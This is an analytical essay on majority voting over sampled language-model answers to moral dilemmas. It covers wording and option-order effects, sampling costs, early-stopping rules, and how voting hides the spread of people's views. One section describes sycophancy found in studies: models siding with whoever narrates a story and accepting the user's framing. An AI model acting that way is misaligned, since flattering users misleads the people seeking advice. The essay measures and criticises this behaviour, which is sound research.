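Suppose *p̄* is 0.6 and *τ* is 0.2. Fifteen samples on one wording estimate the average share with a standard error of 0.23. Five samples on each of three wordings reduce this to 0.16, and one sample on each of fifteen wordings reduces it to 0.13. With a single wording, the error never falls below 0.20, however many samples are drawn. For a fixed number of samples, more wordings always give a more precise average. But a developer needs at least two samples per wording to distinguish disagreement between wordings from sampling noise.

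Sauter and Schirmer spread 60 samples per scenario over three forms of the question and two orders of the options, as Scherrer and colleagues had done. Showing each option first equally often is called counterbalancing, and the Royal Society's release recommends it along with varied prompts. Counterbalancing is easy with two options, but five verdicts have 120 possible orders, so a developer would do better to shuffle them for every sample.

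Counterbalancing the order of the options cancels a bias toward the first option in the average but doesn't remove it from the individual answers. Averaging across wordings can also produce a ranking of several options that no single wording supports. The counts for each order and wording therefore need to be kept after pooling.

Deciding which wordings to include is a harder problem. Sauter and Schirmer's three forms change how the prompt asks for a choice but not how it describes the dilemma, so pooling over them doesn't correct for differences between a boyfriend's and a girlfriend's accounts of the same events. There is also no neutral list of wordings, and averaging over ten versions sympathetic to one side still favours that side.

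In a real advice service the user supplies only one version, so a developer would need another model to paraphrase it. Paraphrases can alter the facts. If one drops the girlfriend's history of anxiety, for example, the votes on it are about a different case. Two reviewers checked 100 of the versions that Gemini wrote for van Nuenen and Sachdeva. Both found the central conflict intact in every version, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 of them and the other in 8.

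Telling the model which moral rule to apply might make its answers depend less on the wording. Bonagiri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a human-written rule with each question, and its consistency score rose from 0.438 to 0.548 on 500 handpicked questions. Some of that rise may have come from answers repeating the rule. Someone would also have to choose the rule, and for most disputed questions that choice largely decides the verdict.

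Nokhiz and colleagues found contradictions in models' answers even when the prompts hinted at a moral theory. They wrote four scenarios and framed each in three ways for deontology, three for utilitarianism and three for virtue ethics. Three small open models answered all 36 prompts. With help from Gemini, the researchers translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between answers to the same scenario under the same theory.

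The paper reports contradiction rates of up to 78%, but that maximum comes from one scenario under one theory, where 7 of 9 pairs of answers conflicted. Across all the published results, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted (about 18%), and two-thirds of the combinations of model, scenario and theory had no conflicts. The overall averages printed for utilitarianism and virtue ethics (0.22 and 0.1375) are also higher than those implied by the individual results (about 0.19 and 0.08).

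The scenario behind the 78% concerns a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband, and a child who tells her that he is at the grocery store. One framing calls the lie a violation of a universal duty and asks if "this" is morally correct, where "this" means lying. Another says that telling the truth would put a rigid rule above protecting her and asks the same question, but here "this" means telling the truth. A model could sensibly answer "no" to one and "yes" to the other. The study also used one answer per prompt, so chance differences between runs could have caused some of the contradictions. The result is weak evidence about pure rewording, but the framings show how easily a paraphrase can change the question.

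### Consistency and validity

A program that answered "not wrong" to every question would have perfect repeat agreement, and its verdict would never change with wording or option order. It would be useless as a moral adviser because its answer would not depend on what anyone had done. Validity here means that a verdict responds to the morally relevant facts. Testing for it requires changes to the question that should alter the verdict as well as changes that should not.

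Even in less extreme cases, one model can be more consistent than another but less accurate. Bonagiri and colleagues found no significant correlation between consistency and accuracy on two non-moral benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Falcon-7B had the highest consistency score of nine models, at 0.577, but answered only 34.3% of questions correctly. Mistral-7B was less consistent, at 0.421, but answered 56.7% correctly.

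De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues saw the same separation within one model when they trained it to argue better. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that the duties in each could not all be met. Gemma-4 4B, a small model from Google, wrote arguments about a dilemma in groups of eight. The same model then compared them in pairs, in both orders, and the training rewarded the arguments it preferred. The researchers then tested the model on material it had not trained on.

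| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the reference moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row measures consistency and the other three measure validity. Option-order flips fell by more than half on the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, but sycophancy barely changed. Accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8). A developer who tracked only option-order flips would have concluded that the model's moral judgment had improved.

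Showing the untrained model four chosen examples reduced flips further, to 2.1%, and lowered sycophancy to 26.8%. But with these examples, the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts and classed 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios as impossible to resolve, up from 5. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model under pressure to give a verdict uses the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt.

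The evidence comes from one small model, with a single training run for each version, and choosing the expected moral of a fable is only a rough test of moral judgment. The gain in consistency came from training, so the results don't show how voting would affect sycophancy or accuracy.

Voting handles sycophancy especially poorly. Suppose a model sides with whoever is telling the story in 90% of samples. If the boyfriend and the girlfriend each submit their own account of the tea, a majority vote over five samples will side with each of them on their own account 99% of the time, usually with at least four of the five votes. Paraphrasing his account wouldn't reveal the problem, because every paraphrase would still be his side. The developer would also have to run her account, which his prompt doesn't contain.

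## How many samples are worth paying for

Voting over fifteen samples costs about fifteen times as much as a single answer, because providers charge by the token and each sample is a complete answer. Rules that stop sampling early can cut that bill by two-thirds on easy questions. They save much less on close moral questions, where a developer may do better to spend the money on something else.

### Tokens, money and waiting time

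Suppose the user's story and the instructions take up 600 tokens, and the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning and verdict. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. One sample would cost 0.62 cents (0.12 for the prompt and 0.5 for the answer), and fifteen would cost 9.3 cents. Fifteen samples would cost 18.6 cents with Claude Opus 5.5 and about half a cent with Claude Haiku 5.5. These sums are small for one user, but a service that answers 100,000 questions a day with Sonnet would pay $9,300 a day for fifteen samples per question, instead of $620 for one.

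The length of the reasoning affects the cost as much as the number of samples does. At Sonnet's price, fifteen answers of 2,600 tokens each, close to the longest average Madur measured, would cost 41 cents.

Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait, which suits research better than live advice. Running the 2,939 Reddit dilemmas fifteen times each would cost about $273 at full price and $137 as a batch. Anthropic also charges less for reusing a stored prompt, but in this example the prompt accounts for only a fifth of the bill.

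*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on how models respond to pressure on moral dilemmas, left Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of one of its three studies because of the sampling cost. The model does not return token probabilities, so the researchers had to draw 20 samples for each distribution of answers they needed. With a model that does return them, a single call can give the whole distribution for a one-token answer. This shortcut doesn't work with a chain of thought, because each chain leads to its own set of probabilities.

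Taking more samples doesn't have to make the user wait longer, because the developer can send all fifteen requests at once and the user then waits only for the slowest. If the model instead criticises and rewrites its own answer, each step has to wait for the previous one to finish.

### Small gains for strong models

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, argues that repeated sampling has become wasteful as models have improved. Loo tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, and compared one chain of thought with 3, 5, 10 and 15, plus 20 for Flash-Lite.

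On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents, Flash-Lite scored 0.4 percentage points higher with twenty samples than with one, a difference of one question out of 250. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Flash-Lite's accuracy rose until about ten samples, levelled off, and fell slightly beyond fifteen. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Going from one sample to fifteen gained it at most eight questions and used about fifteen times the tokens.

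Loo attributes the fall to extra samples adding stray errors on problems the model had already solved. Such errors should rarely change the result of a plain vote, because a few stray answers can't outvote a large majority. But instead of counting votes, Loo had a second model read all the samples and pick the most consistent answer, and that model may have made more mistakes with more text to read. Loo also gives no margins of error, so the fall could be due to chance.

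### Voting against other uses of the same tokens

Even when a vote adds little to a strong model, it can still be the best use of extra tokens. Wang, Jain and colleagues argued in 2024 that many elaborate prompting methods look good only because they use more tokens than the single chain of thought they are compared with. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested this claim more rigorously by counting every token the model generated under each method, including criticisms and discarded drafts, and comparing the result with a vote that used the same number of tokens.

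The test covered seven methods, three small Qwen2.5 models, and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Of the 36 comparisons, 28 used the two smallest models. No method reliably beat the vote, and ten comparisons were reliably worse. In all ten, the model inspected its own work by criticising and rewriting an answer, reflecting and trying again, or choosing the best of eight samples. Only two of the ten remain significant after a stricter correction for running 36 tests at once, but all 18 self-inspection comparisons scored below the vote.

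Mirzaei also compared two ways of using the same samples in the best-of-eight method. Either the model read its eight answers and chose one, or a program counted them. Counting scored 5 to 17 points higher with the two smaller models. With the largest, which has 7 billion parameters, it scored 1 to 2 points higher, which could be chance.

The same experiment shows how the gain from voting depends on the model:

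| Qwen2.5 model | GSM8K, one sample | GSM8K, vote of 16 | MATH-500, one sample | MATH-500, vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.1% | 80.9% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| 3B | 84.4% | 89.0% | 55.7% | 69.3% |
| 7B | 90.1% | 93.4% | 67.9% | 74.4% |

On GSM8K, the gain from voting fell from 10.8 points for the smallest model to 3.3 for the largest. Most of the gain also came from the first few samples. On MATH-500, the largest model reached 73.0% by voting over about five samples, and the next eleven added only 1.4 points.

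Loo's and Mirzaei's results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Mirzaei compares voting with another method that costs the same, while Loo compares it with using no extra tokens. A model that already scores 98% can gain at most two percentage points from any method.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, found that voting beat nearly all the more elaborate methods for models trained to reason, on mathematics, science and programming questions. General-purpose models could not match the reasoning models even with 256 samples. A developer with money for many samples may therefore get more from a few samples of a better model.

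None of these three studies tested moral questions. Loo's point probably carries over to models that rarely change their moral verdicts. Mirzaei's result is weaker evidence about moral advice because, as Mirzaei notes, criticism of a mathematics solution can only change a single right or wrong answer, whereas criticism may do more for open-ended writing. A rewrite could make a moral explanation more considerate or complete without changing its verdict, and a vote on verdicts would not measure that improvement.

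### How early stopping works

Most questions don't need the full number of samples, so several methods decide when to stop as the answers come in. The early-stopping method of Li and colleagues works as follows:

1. Draw a small group of samples. Most of their tests used five.
2. If all five give the same answer, stop and return it.
3. Otherwise, draw five more and check whether those five agree with each other.
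4. If the total reaches a limit of 40 without a unanimous group, return the most common answer among all 40.

With early stopping, GPT-4, now an old model, needed an average of 8 samples on GSM8K instead of 40, with no loss of accuracy. On the harder MATH problems, with samples drawn in groups of eight up to a limit of 64, it needed 42. Llama-2 7B, which is also old and much weaker, needed 62 on the same problems, so early stopping saved almost nothing.

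The method is riskier on a question with only two possible verdicts. If a model answers "wrong" and "not wrong" equally often, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of eight groups of five answers will be unanimous. The program would then stop and return a verdict whose unanimity was due to chance.

Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023, checks the count after every sample instead. As *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes it, the rule considers only the votes for the two leading answers, *v*₁ and *v*₂. It starts by treating every possible true share θ of the leader as equally likely, then calculates the probability that the leader would keep its majority if sampling went on forever:

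$$P(\theta > 0.5), \qquad \theta \sim \text{Beta}(v_1+1,\; v_2+1)$$

Sampling stops when this probability passes a threshold. The probability is 93.75% after three votes to none and 96.9% after four to none, so a 95% threshold would stop sampling at 4–0, 6–1 or 8–2. Each dissenting vote requires several more samples.

Checking repeatedly makes a misleading lead more likely to appear by chance, so the real error rate can be higher than the threshold implies. *CITE* (2026) presents a rule whose limit on errors holds no matter when sampling stops, provided the likely leading answer is named in advance.

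Other rules use more than the vote count. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) includes the model's confidence in each answer, which reduced the average from 16 samples to 6.7 on five reasoning benchmarks and kept accuracy within 0.4 points. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) lists methods that divide a fixed number of samples among many questions and give more to the uncertain ones. That would suit a researcher with thousands of dilemmas better than a service that answers one user at a time. All of these rules set how many complete answers to draw. *MARS* (2026) describes a newer approach that checks the answers while the model is still writing and stops the chains once the majority has held for long enough.

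Close questions need many samples under any reliable stopping rule. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *BARS* that, with two options, the average number of samples such a rule needs grows at least with the inverse square of the gap between the options' shares. Strict guarantees require far more samples than that minimum. The strictest version of their own rule can stop only once the samples show, with 95% confidence, that the leader is at least ten points ahead. That takes about 100 to 200 samples when the split is 90 to 10, and more than 20,000 when it is 60 to 40.

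### Three samples, then fifteen

A simpler rule for moral questions is to draw three samples, stop if they all agree, and otherwise draw twelve more and take the majority of all fifteen. If the likelier of two verdicts has a true share of *p*, the average number of samples is

$$3 + 12\,[1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3]$$

because the program draws the last twelve only when the first three disagree.

| True share of the likelier verdict | Average samples | Stops at three | Stops on the minority verdict | Returns the likelier verdict | Likelier verdict wins a full vote of 15 |
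|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.7 | 86% | 0.01% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 8.8 | 52% | 0.8% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.6 | 11.6 | 28% | 6.4% | 77.1% | 78.7% |

The rule gives nearly the same verdicts as a full vote of fifteen, and it uses less than a third as many samples when the model is almost certain. At a true share of 0.6, it saves only about three samples. In 28% of those cases it also returns three matching answers, although a full vote would usually have shown the split.

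If chain-of-thought samples disagreed as often as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's three runs did on the Reddit dilemmas, the rule would use about 3.5 samples on average for GPT-4.1 and 4.6 for DeepSeek V3. The user would wait for at most two rounds of answers, since the samples in each stage can run in parallel, while a rule that checks after every sample might take fifteen rounds.

Liu and colleagues tested a similar rule on 80 questions each from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Stopping after three identical answers in a row took an average of 4.3 samples on GSM8K and 6.0 on MATH, and was as accurate as a 16-sample vote on both. However, a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so three samples rarely match by chance. If a model is evenly split between two moral verdicts, three samples will match a quarter of the time.

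### What to do when the samples split

Extra samples can make a moral verdict steadier, but they add no facts about the case. Suppose fifteen samples on the tea story split 8 to 7 between "no one at fault" and "narrator at fault", and the model's true rate of "no one at fault" is 55%. A majority vote would need about 270 samples to return that verdict 95% of the time, which would cost $1.67 at the Sonnet price. The verdict in about 45% of those samples would still be "narrator at fault".

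A forced choice can also exaggerate a small difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare pairs of replies to 29 tasks, 50 times each. When the models scored the replies separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. When asked which reply was better, they still regularly picked a winner.

Asking the user for a missing fact is often cheaper than drawing more samples, and the discarded reasoning may show which fact to ask for. If eight samples rest on the assumption that caffeine makes the girlfriend slightly restless and seven on the assumption that it gives her panic attacks, the program can ask how badly it affects her. Having the model read all fifteen chains would cost about 1.5 cents, and writing the question would add less than a cent. If the user's reply raises the true share of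 one verdict to 0.9, a vote of three new samples will return that verdict 97% of the time. Either the reply or another 255 samples might fail to settle the verdict.

If the samples contain the same facts and differ only in how much weight each fact gets, a follow-up question won't help. The program can instead give both sides, with the main reason for each.

Passing the case to a person costs the most, and a rule that does so whenever the samples disagree will hand over many cases unnecessarily. In Liu and colleagues' main test, their rule refused to answer 15 of the 80 GSM8K questions and 40 of the 80 MATH questions because the samples were too divided for its budget. Accuracy on the remaining questions was 93.8% for GSM8K and 82.5% for MATH, compared with 88.8% and 73.8% for a majority vote of 16 samples on every question, although with so few questions these gains could be chance. But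 the majority answer would have been correct on 10 of the 15 refused GSM8K questions and 26 of the 40 refused MATH questions, so a person would have reviewed about two correct answers for every mistake.

Whether a person reviews the answer should depend on the stakes as well as on how much the samples disagree, because samples can agree on a wrong answer. Even if fifteen samples agree on who should receive a kidney, a hospital should still have a person review the decision. Human review of a quarrel over tea is hard to justify, even if the samples split evenly.

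### When three to five samples are enough

In Yagubyan's results, a single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. A vote of three matched it about 90% of the time, and eleven runs were needed to reach 95%. On the easier half of the tasks, three runs were enough for 95%, while the harder half needed fifteen to reach 90%. Only two of the 29 tasks concerned ethics, and the models were choosing between written replies, so the exact numbers may not apply to moral verdicts.

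Three to five samples are enough to catch an occasional slip when the model strongly favours one verdict and a mistake would do little harm. They suit everyday advice where the user can read the reasons and disagree. They also work as a first check to identify questions that need more attention. Yagubyan recommends five to ten runs for this first check, followed by 20 to 50 for ambiguous cases.

A few samples can all agree even when a model's answers are split. If the model gives one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%, five samples will all agree 33% of the time, and fifteen about 4%. A researcher who wants to compare how divided two models are on a particular dilemma needs at least fifteen samples from each, and preferably more.

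If the budget covers only five samples, it is usually better to use a different wording of the question for each one, which costs almost the same as using one wording for all five.

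## What voting does to the range of moral views

A majority vote shows the user only one verdict. Suppose the model answers 15 times about the tea story, finding no one at fault in 9 samples and the narrator at fault in 6. The vote hides the 6, which is an improvement if they were mistakes. But it's impossible to tell from the count alone whether they were mistakes or a view many thoughtful people would share, in which case hiding them is a loss.

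### Three kinds of spread

The spread of a model's samples describes how often one model, given one prompt at one temperature, reaches each verdict. A survey can measure disagreement among people in a particular group. Disagreement among defensible moral positions depends on the arguments for them, and counting supporters can't measure it because the number of people who hold a view doesn't show how good its arguments are.

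The spread of samples doesn't measure disagreement among people. Lowering the temperature makes the samples more alike without changing anyone's opinion. A model's verdicts may split because some samples misread a sentence that every human reader understood, or they may all agree on a question that divides people. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes an item that 60% of people label one way and 40% the other. A model that predicts the majority label with complete confidence gets that label right, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% who chose the other one.

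Models' uncertainty and people's disagreement are only loosely related. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compared the two on tasks that ask whether a statement follows from a text or a picture. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median correlation was 0.235 for texts and 0.147 for pictures. Those tasks aren't moral ones, but a similar mismatch appeared in a 2024 study of moral dilemmas by Takemoto, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The study used the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes. Larger models shared people's overall preferences but expressed them almost without exception, while people's answers were more mixed.

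### The pluralistic moral gap

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured the mismatch between human and model judgments on everyday dilemmas. They collected posts from the second half of 2024 on r/AmITheAsshole and kept every commenter's verdict instead of only the most popular one. To make it harder for models to recognise the posts, they had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's language. They asked it three times whether each retelling came from the forum, and kept the 7.2% of stories that it never recognised. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", an average of 32 per dilemma.

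Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, so a story with 32 human judgments got 32 samples from each model. The gap for dilemma *i* is the difference between the two shares of "acceptable" verdicts:

$$\Delta_i = \left|P_i^{\text{human}}(\text{acceptable}) - P_i^{\text{model}}(\text{acceptable})\right|$$

If 55% of people and 85% of samples call an act acceptable, the gap is 0.30.

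At temperature 1, the best single models came from OpenAI and had an average gap of about 0.25, although an appendix lists one of them, o1, at 0.23. A panel that mixed answers from all the models did slightly better, at 0.22. Models told to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender didn't beat the best single models. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

Two simple strategies would do about as well as an average gap of 0.25 on these dilemmas, which are spread almost evenly over five levels of consensus, from 50–60% agreement among people to 90–100%. A model that tossed a coin would average about 0.25, because it would come close on the most divided dilemmas and miss badly on the clear ones. A model that always gave the verdict most people chose would also average about 0.25, but its large misses would be on the divided dilemmas.

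The models matched people closely when nearly everyone agreed, but when people were almost evenly divided, the gap between model and human judgments rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.3 for the panel. In these divided cases, even the best models frequently settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that models and people gave. They used a program that extracts moral values from text and sorted the results into 60 groups, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of all mentions in the models' explanations and 35.2% in people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine values appeared on both top-ten lists, so the models mostly repeated the values most common among people and mentioned the rest much less often than people did.

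The prompt asked for the verdict first, so these explanations may not show what produced the verdicts, though they are what a user would read. Drawing more samples from one model would mostly repeat the same few values, so some of the range of moral views is missing even before voting.

### Sampling from human value profiles

To narrow the gap, Russo and colleagues gave each sample a different set of values to reason from. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, works as follows:

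1. Count how often each of the 60 values occurs in people's explanations, both overall and for each topic. A statistical model (a Dirichlet distribution) keeps the pattern for each topic fairly close to the overall one.
2. For a dilemma with 32 human judgments, draw 32 value profiles from the pattern for its topic. A profile might give honesty a weight of 0.5, care 0.3 and respect 0.2.
3. Put one profile into each prompt and have the model judge the dilemma by it.
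4. Count the verdicts.

The average gap fell from 22 percentage points for the panel to 8, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement. On the dilemmas that divided people most, it fell from 31 points to 5. The ten most common values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Profiles based on the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a standard framework in psychology, brought no improvement, so the finer list of values seems to matter.

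The reported gaps are surprisingly small. With 32 human judgments and 32 samples per dilemma, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 8 points even if the model matched people's true split exactly. On the most divided dilemmas chance would produce 8 to 10 points, so the reported 5 is hard to explain unless those dilemmas had many more comments than average. Profiles chosen by topic also match the split on each individual dilemma surprisingly well. The overall value counts came from the whole dataset, so the test dilemmas helped to shape the profiles. The method probably does spread out a model's verdicts, but the size of the improvement needs confirming on new dilemmas.

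### The gap before and after a vote

Russo and colleagues did not test voting, but their measure can show what it does. Suppose people split 55 to 45 in favour of "acceptable" and a model's samples split 60 to 40. If each user gets one sample, the gap is 0.05. If the developer takes one vote, "acceptable" wins and every user gets the stored result, the gap is 0.45. If each user gets a fresh vote, the gap grows with the number of samples:

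| Samples per reply | Users who get "acceptable" | Gap from people's 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.13 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.24 |
| 65 | 95% | 0.40 |
| Very many | 100% | 0.45 |

Voting can also narrow the gap. Let *s* be the share of samples that give the model's likelier verdict and *h* the share of people who agree with it. A very large vote changes the gap from |*h* − *s*| to 1 − *h*, which is an improvement only if

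$$h > \frac{1+s}{2}$$

If 80% of samples give the same answer, voting brings the replies closer to people's views only when more than 90% of people agree with that answer. At 95%, the gap between the share of replies and the share of people falls from 0.15 to 0.05, because voting removes answers that few people would give. If the model favours the opposite side from most people, voting makes the mismatch much worse. With 60% of samples but only 45% of people on one side, the gap grows from 0.15 to 0.55.

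The results at temperature 0 come close to a direct test of voting. Because the prompt required the verdict first, a model without hidden reasoning gives its most likely verdict at temperature 0, which is also the verdict a very large vote would return. The average gap was wider at temperature 0 than at temperature 1 for every model. It was 0.34 versus 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 versus 0.29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.34 versus 0.31 for Qwen 1.5. With a chain of thought before the verdict, temperature 0 and voting could give different verdicts.

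### Three forms of pluralism

A wide gap is a fault only if the model is supposed to match the spread of people's views. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define three ways a model can be pluralistic, meaning it represents diverse values and perspectives.

Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a specified perspective, such as a philosophy or a culture. Distributional pluralism, which Russo and colleagues measure, means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does.

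| Form | What it would mean for the tea story | Effect of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | One reply explains why some people would fault the narrator and others would fault no one | Drops every losing verdict |
| Steerable | Asked to put personal choice first, the model judges the story on that basis | Usually harmless, and can remove slips |
| Distributional | If 55% of a named group find no one at fault, so do 55% of replies | Pushes the share towards 0% or 100% |

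Voting obstructs distributional pluralism most directly, except where people nearly all agree. It also obstructs Overton pluralism, but only at the last step, when the vote discards samples. Sorensen and colleagues suggest drawing several samples, perhaps with prompts that ask for variety, and training a model to combine them into one reply, which could use the samples a vote would discard. However, sampling can supply only views that the model produces, and the models in the Reddit study often gave just one verdict on dilemmas that divided people. Asking for the best case for each verdict would find the missing views more reliably.

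Steerable pluralism is compatible with voting as long as the chosen perspective settles the question. Sorensen and colleagues note that a particular ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma. A vote can then correct for samples in which the model misapplied the framework. If the perspective is that of a group, such as nurses or Catholics, its members may disagree, and voting hides that disagreement too.

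A developer who wanted a model's answers to match a population's would have to start well before the vote, because the training that turns a raw model into an assistant can move the two further apart. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in the United States, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2, now an old model, the distance was 0.37 before this training and 0.53 after it.

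Raising the temperature can spread the answers out again, but it can't change which answers are more likely than others. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested adjusting the temperature and training on people's answers, using a very small Llama model and questions from American opinion surveys. The best single temperature reduced the average distance between the model's answers and people's from 0.22 to 0.17, and training reduced it to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Taking a majority vote on the trained model's answers would undo this closer match.

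Overton pluralism suits advice best, because each user can see the alternatives in one reply, but it has received the least study. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, classified research by its aim and by whose views it used as the standard. Only 4 of their 38 classifications concerned Overton pluralism, compared with 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional pluralism. Tests for Overton pluralism are starting to appear. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes Overton-Bench, which measures how many human viewpoints a model's output covers, and PluralEval, which checks replies against opinions from real online discussions.

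### The case for one steady verdict

If two employees ask their company's assistant whether they may accept the same gift from a supplier, and one is told yes and the other no, the second has a fair complaint, even if the staff are evenly divided about what the rule should be. Like cases should be treated alike, and a random draw is not a relevant difference. A consistent answer also lets people plan, even when the rule is debatable. The company can publish, defend and correct a single answer, but it would struggle to take responsibility for one that changes from employee to employee.

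Sorensen and colleagues accept part of this. They say the randomness in distributional pluralism is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as it may be in customer support, for example.

Matching the distribution of people's views also does little for the individual user. If 45% of people would blame the narrator of the tea story, a perfectly matched model would blame 45% of the users who submitted it, and none of them would learn that most people disagree. Only someone who can read all the replies would see the diversity. Russo and colleagues concede that their measure assumes repeated questioning, while users often get a single reply. So when voting raises the gap from 0.05 to 0.45, the increase overstates what each user loses, because a single sample wouldn't have shown the split either.

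Voting delivers equal treatment only in part, since two employees who describe the same gift differently may still get opposite verdicts.

### The case for showing the split

A bare verdict on a divided question is misleading because it suggests that the matter is more settled than it is. It may also influence what people think, since Krügel and colleagues found that moral advice from a chatbot can change people's judgments. Russo and colleagues presume that people depend on advice most when others would disagree about the answer. The models they tested reflected people's views least well in those same cases.

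Voting can also be unfair to people who hold minority views. A view that 45% of people hold can lose every vote, and if the same people are in the minority on many questions, a service that uses voting may never present their side. A newspaper columnist also gives one verdict, but readers can turn to other columnists, whereas one model may answer the same question for millions of people. Sorensen and colleagues cite earlier work that found outcomes become less fair when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

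A wide audience also includes different cultures. A 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues discusses how to test whether models are morally competent. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, they call the way morality varies across domains and cultures the "problem of pluralism", and say that developing tests for specific cultures may take a global initiative. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes the problem as models' ability to answer from several incompatible perspectives without a stable standpoint of their own.

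Voting does not solve the problem under either description. If a model's most likely verdict reflects one country's customs, voting makes the model give that verdict more consistently to users everywhere. If the model has no stable standpoint, voting makes its answers look as though it has one.

The main danger in showing a split is false balance. If 2 of 15 samples excuse a driver who hits a cyclist and leaves, a reply that presents both sides gives the excuse more credit than it deserves. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but add that the models of 2024 were poor at this. Someone still has to judge which minority answers are reasonable enough to include, and votes and surveys can't settle that.

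The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because a consistent reply can still report disagreement. A developer could tell every user with the tea story that the narrator meant well, that some people would find his questions caring and others controlling, and that much depends on whether his girlfriend had asked him to remind her. This would treat users alike without implying that the question has only one reasonable answer. A company that has to approve or refuse a gift still needs a single decision, but it can record the objections to that decision.

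### Ways to report a split

These invented messages report the 9-to-6 split on the tea story, or people's views of it, in different ways:

| What the user sees | What it rests on | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "No one was at fault." | The winning verdict | Hides the split |
| "No one was at fault (60% agreement)." | The vote share | Looks like a poll, or a 60% chance of being right |
| "The AI reached this verdict in 9 of 15 attempts. This is not a survey of people." | The same count, with its source | Gives no reasons |
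| "This is a close call. Some people would say he was being caring, and others that he was treating her like a child." | Reasons from the samples or from separate prompts | False balance |
| "In a survey of 1,000 British adults, 55% found no one at fault." | Human answers | Needs a survey that rarely exists |

The second message is the most misleading because it leaves out who agreed. People describe polls and juries with phrases like "60% agreement", so a user could easily take it to mean that six in ten people would side with him. Whether users read it that way seems to be untested. The third message uses a few more words to remove most of the ambiguity and show how small the sample was, but a user who wants to know what to say to his girlfriend will learn more from the reasons in the fourth.

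Another option is to ask the model directly how people would split. Ni and colleagues compared this with counting the answers in ten samples, on tasks such as recognising hate speech and judging which chatbot reply was more helpful. On randomly chosen items, asking for the split came closer to people's actual split in 92.5% of 120 comparisons. Counting samples was usually better at picking the majority label. The setup favoured asking for the split, because the prompt for the samples requested the most likely human label, which makes the samples more likely to agree.

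The direct estimates were still poor. On items where between a third and a half of people held the minority view, models that used a chain of thought missed the true share by 19 to 24 percentage points on average. Always answering "half and half" would have missed by at most 17 points. Models trained for long reasoning usually did worse than ordinary ones on these items. The tasks included no moral dilemmas and the models are from 2025 or earlier, but a developer still shouldn't present such an estimate as a poll result.

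The answers a model is allowed to give also affect whether a vote can show a split. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) assembled questions on which people disagree, including Reddit dilemmas with evenly divided verdicts. In an early trial, GPT-4o usually picked a side unless the prompt explicitly allowed a neutral answer. In the main test, five models often stayed neutral when answering a question but tended to take a side when judging two opposing answers, even though they could declare a tie.

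A developer could therefore add "reasonable people disagree" to the possible verdicts, so that a majority vote can return it. Asking a second model to read the samples and pick a winner is riskier, because that makes the second model the judge.

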